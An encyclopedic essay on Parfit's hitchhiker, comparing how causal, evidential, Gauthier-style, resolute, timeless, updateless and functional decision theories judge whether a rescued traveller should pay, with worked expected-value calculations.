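# Parfit's hitchhiker: is it rational to pay for a rescue you have already received?

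## The stranded traveller and why standard decision theories refuse to pay

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about promises and rational choice. A traveller is stranded in a desert, and the only driver who passes will take him home only if he is going to pay afterwards. Once he is home, the driver cannot make him pay, so if he cares only about his own advantage he will keep his money. The traveller cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves without him. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described the case and answered an objection to it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The name came later and fits loosely, since Parfit's traveller is a motorist whose own car has broken down.

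Philosophers use the case to ask whether it can be rational to keep a promise when keeping it brings no further benefit, and to test theories of rational choice. The two leading theories disagree about a good deal, but according to both, the traveller should keep his money once he has been rescued. A driver who predicts that he will do so leaves him in the desert.

### Parfit's version

Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible. He asked whether someone could do worse by that aim because he was devoted to it. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he will get away with it, and often misjudges, does badly, but Parfit blames the thief's incompetence, not the theory. The interesting cases are those where a person makes no such mistakes and still does worse because of the kind of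 person he is.

Parfit calls that kind of person "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. This is a weaker condition than selfishness, because such a person can love his family and can help a friend out of affection, with no thought of gain.

Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would find the work boring and be even unhappier, so it is better for her to be someone who sometimes acts against her own happiness. This example works only if self-interest is measured by happiness. If a life goes well when a person gets what he or she most wants, Kate's overwork may be good for her because it makes her books better. Parfit therefore needed another example for readers who do not measure self-interest by happiness, and he used a traveller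 stranded in the desert.

The traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He has nothing to pay with now, so he promises to pay on arrival. He is also transparent, meaning that he cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he is never self-denying, which means he never does what is worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break the promise. Since he can't hide this, the driver knows it too and leaves him to spend the night in the desert. If the traveller had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him, the driver would have taken him home.

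An obvious objection is that the traveller could simply decide to keep his promise. That decision would get him home, which is better for him, so a never self-denying person ought to make it. Parfit replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." Deciding to pay requires some belief that one will pay, and this traveller has conclusive evidence that he won't. If he does manage to decide, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying.

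But the belief might be false. A traveller who wrongly believed he had changed could promise sincerely, get his ride, and then discover at home that he was still never self-denying. He would have had the ride and kept his money. Parfit rules this out by assuming that the traveller would not believe he had changed unless he really had. On that assumption, the objection supports Parfit, since the traveller gets home only by ceasing to be never self-denying.

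### A dying traveller and a selfish driver

Nobody dies in Parfit's original case, but most people now discuss a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is perfectly selfish and is also Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny, fleeting facial expressions. He wants $100, which the traveller would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. The traveller agrees, but the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him to die, to which Yudkowsky adds, "If only you weren't so rational!"

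With the traveller's life now at stake, Yudkowsky's driver has to be selfish, because a kind driver might rescue a dying man for nothing. The traveller has to be selfish as well. Yudkowsky concedes in a later wiki entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, that a decent person would pay out of honesty, but the puzzle is about what happens to someone guided only by his theory of rational choice. In the entry, the driver also asks follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller has really thought through what he will do in town. These questions serve the same purpose as Parfit's added assumption, because a traveller who hasn't thought it through might sincerely but wrongly say that he will pay.

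In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the price of the rescue at $1,000 and make dying in the desert as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The dollar amounts represent how much he cares about each outcome. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and cannot enforce payment in town.

### Where the two standard theories part

Both standard theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that would cause the best expected outcome, while evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given everything the agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as tracking an act's efficacy and EDT as tracking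 its auspiciousness.

An act that makes a good outcome more likely is usually also good news about that outcome. Studying for an exam makes a pass more likely, and learning that one is going to study is good news about passing. The standard example of an act that is good news without making the outcome more likely comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed which he would do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that he would leave the $1,000 behind. The contents can't change now.

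EDT recommends taking one box. Given that he takes one, the chance that the million is there is 99%, so his expected payoff is $990,000. Given that he takes both, the chance is 1%, and his expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. CDT recommends taking both. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. His choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so *q* is the same whichever act he considers. One box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

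The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal argument with a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to get as much money as possible. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend would advise taking both. The chooser already knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, so it seems he should do it. Defenders of taking one box point out that most people who do so leave with a million, while most who take two leave with a thousand. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with CDT and counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

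### Why both refuse in town

Like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, the traveller faces someone who predicts his choice and rewards him for being willing to give up $1,000. But evidential and causal reasoners, who disagree about whether to take one box, both refuse to pay the driver.

A traveller who follows CDT or EDT doesn't pay, because by the time he chooses, he knows he has been rescued. Suppose the driver has misread him, as happens one time in a hundred, and he is now standing at the cash machine. If he follows CDT, he considers what paying would cause. The ride is over, so paying can't affect whether he was rescued and would only make him $1,000 poorer. If he follows EDT, he considers what paying would be evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news because it is evidence about the contents of a box the chooser can't see into. Here the traveller can see that he is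 in town, so the probability that he was rescued is 1 whether he pays or not, and the only news from paying is that he is $1,000 poorer.

The table compares the two problems. In each, the chooser can give up $1,000 or keep it, and the relevant probabilities are how likely he thinks he is to get the big prize with each choice. In the traveller's problem, the big prize is the rescue, which is worth $1,000,000 to him.

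| Choice | Theory | Chance of the big prize if he gives up the $1,000 | Chance if he keeps it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT | *q* | *q* | keep it |
| Newcomb's problem | EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | give it up |
| Traveller in town | CDT | 1 | 1 | keep it |
| Traveller in town | EDT | 1 | 1 | keep it |

So the case resembles Newcomb's problem with the second box already open. Neal notes that advocates of causal and evidential decision theory widely agree on taking both boxes in that version.

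While still in the desert, the traveller can work through this reasoning. He sees that he will refuse to pay, so he cannot honestly say otherwise, and 99 times in 100 the driver leaves without him. At that point, learning that he was going to pay would be the best possible news, but he cannot pay yet, and by the time he can, he will already know he has been rescued. Under both theories, people should choose whatever is best at the time of decision, a feature that Preston Greene (2013) calls present-directedness in *Rationality and Success*. This shared commitment matters more here than the theories' disagreement over causes and evidence.

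The argument fails without three assumptions. First, the traveller must foresee his own later choice. If he doesn't, he can sincerely say yes and then refuse in town, which is the best result for a selfish man. Second, he must have no means of precommitment, that is, no step he can take in advance that would force him to pay later or make it worth his while. If he could sign an enforceable contract, or leave the driver something worth more than $1,000 as security, both theories would recommend it, because in the desert that step would cause the rescue and also be strong evidence that it will happen. Yudkowsky's driver doesn't want the bother of a small claims case, which rules out enforcement through the courts. Third, paying must be worse for the traveller than refusing. If refusing would cause him more than $1,000 worth of guilt, he has a selfish reason to pay and the problem doesn't arise.

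### What each disposition is worth

A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way when a certain situation arises. Call a traveller who is disposed to pay on arrival a payer, and one who is disposed to keep his money a refuser. Suppose the driver is right about payers 99% of the time, and right about refusers equally often. Counting a free ride as zero, their prospects in the desert are:

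- Payer: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuser: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The payer is ahead by $979,010. A refuser who follows CDT or EDT would agree with this arithmetic, and while still in the desert he should be willing to spend nearly that much on a device that would turn him into a payer.

How good does the driver have to be? Let the ride be worth *V*, the price be *c*, and the driver's accuracy be *p*. Measured from the baseline of staying in the desert, a payer expects *p*(*V* − *c*), since he gets the ride and pays for it when the driver reads him correctly. A refuser expects (1 − *p*)*V*, since he rides free when the driver makes a mistake. Being a payer is better when

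*p*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to *p* > *V* / (2*V* − *c*).

The example hardly needs the driver to be an expert in facial expressions. With *V* at $1,000,000 and *c* at $1,000, the break-even accuracy is about 50.03%, barely better than chance. (In Newcomb's problem, Neal puts the point at which EDT switches to one box at 50.05%. The traveller's figure is slightly lower because a payer whom the driver misreads keeps his $1,000.) In his wiki entry, Yudkowsky allows for a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces. With Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, if the driver were right only 70% of the time, payers would expect to lose $300,700 and refusers $700,000.

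The result depends on the price being small relative to the value of the ride. If the driver wants half of what the ride is worth, the driver's accuracy has to exceed two thirds, and as the price approaches the full value, the driver has to be nearly infallible. In Parfit's original case, the traveller offers a great reward to avoid one bad night, and a blush or tone of voice always gives him away. With so large a reward for avoiding one bad night, the result may well require that the driver can always tell whether he will pay.

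Assuming that the driver judges payers and refusers equally accurately is also a simplification. A suspicious driver might wrongly turn away many payers while catching almost every refuser. Being a payer is better when the rate at which the driver picks up payers, divided by the rate for refusers, exceeds *V* / (*V* − *c*). Here that threshold is about 1.001, so the driver needs to be only slightly more likely to pick up payers than refusers.

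The theories agree on this arithmetic, but it compares two kinds of traveller in the desert, whereas a traveller in town is choosing between two acts, worth −$1,000 and $0. Defenders of CDT face the same gap between the best disposition and the best act in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response open to them, which is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Applied to the desert, this would mean that a rational traveller should make himself into a payer if he can, and that he will then act irrationally at the cash machine. Many people find that hard to accept and think that paying is rational. The question is whether the disposition to pay being the better one to have makes it rational to pay.

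## Parfit and Gauthier on whether a useful disposition makes an act rational

Parfit thought that it can be rational to become a payer and still irrational to pay. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought that if it is rational to become a payer, it is rational to pay.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aim it gives them achieve it less well as a result. The Self-interest Theory is self-defeating in this way for the never self-denying traveller, who spends the night in the desert. Parfit does not think this counts against the theory. The only aim it gives the traveller is that his life go as well as possible. Being trustworthy would serve that aim better, so according to the theory he should make himself trustworthy if he can. If he could change and doesn't, he has gone against the theory. Parfit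 compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate and is not to blame if the patient stays and dies.

Paying is still irrational by the theory's standard, so the theory recommends acquiring a disposition to act irrationally. Parfit describes a case in which any plausible theory would recommend acquiring such a disposition, so this need not be a defect.

In a case Parfit calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family so that they can't report his car. If he refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious. The man remembers reading the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats, and drinks a drug that makes him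 briefly insane. He begs the robber to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

The man was rational to take the drug, and he would have been irrational to take an antidote while the robber was still there. But he still acted irrationally under the drug's influence. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. The case refutes a principle he labels G1: if it is rational for someone to give himself a motive, and irrational for him to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. Kate, the overworked writer, can say something similar. Her exhausting work is irrational by the theory's standard, but she need not think herself irrational, because the desire behind it does her more good than harm.

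To become a payer, though, the traveller may need a new belief as well as a new motive. Perhaps nobody can become trustworthy while thinking it irrational to keep promises when doing so is worse for them. On the Self-interest Theory, it would then be rational for him to make himself believe that keeping such promises is rational. He might have to hire a hypnotist to give him this belief and make him forget the hypnosis, since he could hardly keep the belief if he remembered why he had it. Would the belief's usefulness be any evidence that it is true?

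Parfit's test case has two people on a desert island, both transparent. One has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. To escape, the slave becomes a threat-ignorer and makes himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. This will probably work, because a threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening someone who will not give in. Then the master has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and they both die. His refusal was disastrous for him and did nobody any good, so Parfit judges it irrational, although the slave was rational to acquire the belief behind it. This refutes a second principle, G2: if it is rational for someone to make himself believe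 that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

Parfit claims here only that the usefulness of being a payer does not show that paying is rational. He allows that there may be some other reason to think it rational to keep a costly promise, and later in the book he argues against the Self-interest Theory altogether.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when breaking them would be better for him. He will not cooperate with people he expects to cheat him, and where no such agreement is possible, he does what is best for himself.

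Parfit had pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat. Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. He then worked out how accurately others must read them for constrained maximization to be advantageous.

Say that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Not cooperating is worth *u′* to each party and cooperating is worth *u″*, with *u″* greater than *u′* and both between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, he fails to see through him, and gets exploited, with probability *q*. In all other meetings nobody cooperates. The expected payoffs are:

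- Constrained maximizer: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- Straightforward maximizer: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The first is larger when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′* / (*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

If *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, *p*/*q* must exceed 3, so constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are exploited by a cheat. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio must exceed 11.

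The first term on the right is the traveller's threshold in different symbols. A free ride improves on the desert by *V*, and a ride he pays for improves on it by *V* − *c*. Substituting these for 1 − *u′* and *u″* − *u′* gives *V*/(*V* − *c*), the ratio by which the driver has to favour payers over refusers. The second term is the loss from being exploited, which the traveller avoids because he has already had his ride when his turn comes to pay. His condition is therefore much easier to meet than the one for Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

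Critics have criticized the calculation as an account of how whole societies come to cooperate. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), people must be able to detect one another's dispositions, and how well each of them does so must be common knowledge. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning applies only to a single person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on all their choices, so nobody can take it as given. This matters little in the desert, where only the traveller has a disposition to choose.

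Even if the sums are right, they only show which disposition is better to have. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier first claims that it is rational to acquire the disposition, and then that it is rational to act on it once one has it. Parfit accepts the first claim, at least for people who cannot deceive others, and rejects the second.

### The farmer who retires to Florida

Gauthier defended the second claim most fully eight years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that, and both would do better harvesting together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where he will never see anyone from the district again, and he does not care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would take effort and gain him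 nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't help, and each of them harvests alone. He is in the traveller's position, and she is in the driver's.

Suppose she can tell whether an assurance is sincere. The farmer would do best to assure her sincerely that he will help, and then not help. Gauthier agrees that this could happen, since people change their minds, but nobody can plan it, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course of action the farmer can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that this gives the farmer a reason to help when the time comes.

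An objector, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, replies that the farmer has a better reason not to help, since by then refusing is better for him. If he can give the assurance only by convincing himself that helping is rational, he should do so, but that belief will be false. Gauthier thinks this relies on a false parallel between action and belief. A belief can be useful and false because truth is a standard independent of how people reason, but he sees no such independent standard for acts. Gauthier holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. He admits that the objector's position is consistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an available alternative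 does not.

Gauthier adds that keeping an assurance is rational only if one expects to end up better off than if one had never given it. He doesn't discuss the traveller, but the traveller easily meets this condition. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, he is $999,000 better off paying than if he had made no promise and stayed in the desert.

Threats usually fail the condition. In Gauthier's example, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. When one proposes to stop doing his part, the other threatens to let the whole lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and the neighbour who made it carries it out, he is worse off than if he had kept quiet and maintained the lane alone. So it is irrational to carry out the threat, and a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had defended carrying out failed threats in his earlier work on nuclear deterrence,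 but he now withdrew that defence. He made an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may rationally retaliate at a loss if the policy as a whole leaves it better off than it would be without one. But no policy can justify carrying out a threat that brings on a disaster greater than all the policy's benefits.

The condition also rules out some promises that would be worth making, as Gauthier shows with another version of the harvest. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer. Mutual help will be worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4, so promising to help looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than never having made it, so he will not keep it. The most he can sincerely offer is to help if things turn out well. That offer is worth 8 on average to his neighbour, who gets 9 by harvesting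 alone, so she declines. She would have helped a farmer who kept his word regardless. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational deliberation can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time.

### Bombs and coconuts

Parfit finished a reply to Gauthier in 1994 and published it in 2001. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes three principles that might link useful dispositions to rational acts:

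- A: it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that doing so would make one's life go better.
- B: it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
- C: it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

Principle A implies that the slave was rational to refuse the coconut, which Gauthier once accepted. He later moved to B. B does not imply this, because when the master makes the fatal threat, the slave learns that becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out badly. Parfit then supposes that the slave would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. In that case, acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so B implies that it is rational for him to refuse and be blown up, even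 if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit asks why the slave should act on a disposition that will kill him merely because it once saved his life.

That leaves C, which gets every version of the coconut case right but implies that many promises are not worth keeping. Being trustworthy helps people while negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they may do better to lose that disposition, even if only for long enough to break their word. The table shows whether each principle makes it rational to act on the disposition. Parfit does not apply the principles to the traveller, but the results follow directly if the traveller expects to need no more rides.

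| Principle | Traveller in town: rational to pay? | Slave: rational to refuse the coconut? | Slave whose disposition once saved his life: rational to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | no | no |

So none of the three principles implies all the verdicts most people would want: that the traveller should pay and that both slaves should hand over the coconut.

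Parfit also attacks the arguments for linking dispositions to acts at all. Gauthier at first started from the Self-interest Theory and argued that it would be better for people to believe his own theory instead. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false because the two conflict, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. Gauthier later dropped this starting point and simply argued that accepting his theory is better for people. But a useful belief can be false, as Gauthier accepted when he imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

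Parfit's other main argument is that the acts are often mere side effects of the useful disposition. While the drug lasts, the man in the robbery case beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Gauthier had replied that these acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. In response, Parfit adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts now achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they are still rational because they come from a useful disposition, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He thinks the same distinction applies to promises. The disposition to keep an agreement gets a person into it, and actually keeping it is an unwelcome consequence.

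Gauthier could answer some of this from *Assure and Threaten*. His theory there is about ways of deliberating, and a man on the drug isn't deliberating in a way that he could have chosen for its results. The traveller also intends to pay, so paying is not a side effect of his intention in the way that burning manuscripts is a side effect of the drug. Kagan's objection assumes that the truth about which acts are rational does not depend on which way of deliberating serves people best, and Gauthier denies this.

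The slave whose disposition once saved his life is a harder case for Gauthier. By Gauthier's 1994 standard for policies, the slave is better off than if he had never adopted his policy, since without it he would already be dead, so it seems he should refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier could try restricting the theory to cases in which someone gave a benefit in return for the particular act. The traveller would still pay, because the driver gave him the ride in return for the money, and the slave could hand over the coconut. But the restriction would need its own defence, and the fact that it gives the right answers is a weak one.

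### The toxin puzzle, and two positions in between

The driver loses out if the traveller doesn't pay, so people who think the traveller should pay may be moved by fairness. A puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 removes this complication. As Gauthier retells it, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions. Whether you drink doesn't affect whether you get the money, and drinking benefits nobody.

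Kavka thought drinking could not be rational, and that a rational person who sees this will struggle to form the intention to drink. Gauthier thinks you should drink. He points out that most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Simply deciding to drink gets you the same million without the night on the couch. Parfit's view implies that you should become someone who will drink, if you can, and that drinking will then be irrational.

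Two other philosophers hold views between Parfit's and Gauthier's. Both think that having made a plan can affect what it is rational to do later, but neither relies on the general claim that useful dispositions make acts rational.

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defends resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, without an outside device to enforce it. He contrasts the resolute person with one who predicts his own later choices and rules out any plan he expects to abandon. The second person must spend resources on precommitment or go without the benefit, so he does worse by his own standards. This reasoning favours drinking the toxin and paying for the desert rescue, and the traveller need not spend anything on a device that would force him to pay. Parfit's example of the burnt manuscripts does not count against it, because a man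 who burns them in a drugged frenzy is not carrying out a plan.

Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), holds that people can't work everything out again at every moment and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle on plans and have good reason not to reconsider them readily. Yet Bratman does not think it rational to drink the toxin, a disagreement that Gauthier acknowledges in a note. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman asks how a person would feel at the end of the plan about having followed through. Someone who resolved to have one glass of wine with dinner and resisted a second will be glad the next day, but someone who drank the toxin will wish he hadn't, because he would have had the million anyway.

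Gauthier and Bratman both ask the agent to look back, but Gauthier compares following through with never having made the commitment, while Bratman compares it with having made the commitment and then dropped it. The traveller should pay under Gauthier's comparison, but under Bratman's it seems that a purely selfish traveller should refuse, because he would wish he had kept the money. Bratman does not discuss the desert case in these terms, though, and a traveller who would be ashamed of cheating the driver might well be glad he paid.

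### Later versions

Gauthier restated his theory in *Twenty-Five On* (2013) and stopped describing rational cooperators as people who constrain their own maximizing. According to *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his late essays reject the orthodox theory of maximizing choice in favour of one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Leaving the traveller in the desert is not Pareto-optimal, since a ride that he pays for is better for both parties. But a free ride is, because any payment would make the traveller worse off, so Pareto-optimality alone cannot explain why he should pay. The explanation has to come from the idea of cooperation, presumably because a free ride leaves the driver worse off than driving past.

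Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) discusses at length cases in which many small choices, each harmless on its own, add up to a result the chooser thinks is bad. Smoking one more cigarette makes almost no difference, for example, but smoking for thirty years does. Resoluteness is easier to defend in these cases than in the hitchhiker's, because a smoker who gives in every time ends up worse off by his own standards. The traveller makes only one choice in town, and if he breaks his resolution to pay, he is $1,000 richer and has nothing to regret.

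## Updateless and functional decision theory, and their critics

Gauthier and McClennen both appeal to the assurance the traveller gave or the plan he adopted in the desert. Three newer theories, which grew out of AI research, hold that paying is rational without appealing to either. According to these theories, when the traveller asks what would happen if he refused to pay, he should imagine dying in the desert rather than keeping his $1,000, as CDT holds.

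### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are about to work out 123 × 456. Someone who sees the one on Mars display 56,088 knows what the one on Venus displays, although no signal has passed between them. They would still learn the Venus result from the Mars display even if they had known everything about both machines beforehand, as long as they hadn't done the multiplication. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky concludes that a diagram of causes and effects needs an extra point for the answer to the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

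He likewise treats a decision as the answer to a calculation, and other people's predictions may depend on that answer too. His rule is to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The traveller's calculation is about what to do at the cash machine. As Yudkowsky points out in his wiki entry, the answer determines both whether he pays and what he knows in the desert about whether he will, which his face gives away. To evaluate refusing, the traveller sets the answer to "refuse", leaves everything that led up to the calculation unchanged, and works out what follows. His face shows that he won't pay, the driver leaves, and he dies. If he sets the answer to "pay", he gets home $1,000 poorer, so he pays.

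If the traveller holds fixed the fact that he is in town, refusing to pay saves him $1,000. Yudkowsky argues in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that an agent who already knows some consequences of his decision must still recompute what they would have been if he had decided differently. According to the wiki entry, the traveller pays "even without the updateless feature". He is certain that the driver rescued him, but he sets this knowledge aside when he imagines refusing, because the rescue depended on his answer. He would pay even if the driver had predicted his decision without his noticing, so the argument doesn't need a promise.

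The verdict depends on the order in which the traveller imagines refusing and takes into account that he is in town. If the driver is right 99% of the time, imagining a refusal lowers the chance of rescue to 1%. If the traveller then added the fact that he is in town, the chance would return to 100%, and he would keep his money. Yudkowsky's formula holds the "rest of universe" fixed, and he clarifies only in his commentary that this excludes the traveller's presence in town.

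*Timeless Decision Theory* describes a related problem, now known as counterfactual mugging, that Yudkowsky's theory does not cover. An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would have handed over $1,000 on heads. The coin has come up heads, and the predictor asks for the $1,000. People who would pay do better on average, and Yudkowsky thought one should pay, but he had no general theory that implied this. Unlike the traveller's rescue, which depended on his decision, the coin would have come up heads whatever anyone decided, so there is nothing to recompute.

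### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that recommends paying in both cases. Dai imagines the decision-maker as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the smaller one at certain points. For each possible output, the decision-maker works out how every world it cares about would run if it gave that output for that input, and it picks the output with the highest expected value. It never uses its observations to set a world's probability to zero. Worlds in which nothing depends on its response to this input do not affect the comparison.

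In Dai's version of the coin toss, the predictor asks for $100 on heads and pays $10,000 on tails. The response to "heads" matters in both worlds, because the predictor uses it to decide whether to pay on tails. If the predictor is reliable, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. In the traveller's case, the input is "I am in town". Returning "pay" for that input is worth −$10,990 and returning "refuse" is worth −$990,000, the same figures he would calculate in the desert.

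In Dai's original theory, the agent chooses an output only for the input it receives. In later accounts, including Yudkowsky's wiki entry, the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an act to each possible observation. Both approaches give the same result for the traveller, since he has a choice to make only in town.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into functional decision theory (FDT), whose central notion is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. For example, the displays of two calculators working out the same sum both depend on its answer. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Mere correlation doesn't count. If two calculators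 both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink.

CDT and FDT can then share most of their mathematics. Let E stand for expected value, *V* for the value of the outcome, *x* for what the agent has observed, *P* for the agent's beliefs, and *G* for a diagram of what depends on what. "Do" means setting one item in the diagram by hand and recalculating whatever depends on it.

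- CDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets the output of the decision procedure, so any accurate prediction of that output changes with it. In CDT's formula, the observation *x* stays true throughout the calculation, whereas in FDT's it only identifies which output the agent is setting, such as the output for "I am in town". The scenario the traveller imagines under FDT can therefore be one where he is not in town, which is why he pays.

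In town, he can reason that the driver, back in the desert, was predicting how this reasoning would end. If it ends in paying, the driver very probably took him home, and he is $1,000 poorer. If it ends in refusing, the driver very probably left him behind, and he never got to reason in town. Paying is therefore far better. He never doubts that he is in town. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which help him choose but are not among his beliefs.

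### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind in a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicted that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The chooser now sees that both are full. Seeing the million corresponds to being in town, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying.

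Let *q* be the probability that the chooser would take both boxes if he found the large one empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, his prospects are:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

(The paper has a misprint in the second total.) Nobody has a reason to leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty, so *q* should be 1, which gives $990,010 and $11,000. The equivalence is exact, because these are the traveller's −$10,990 and −$990,000 with $1,001,000 added to each, for his life and the $1,000 in his account.

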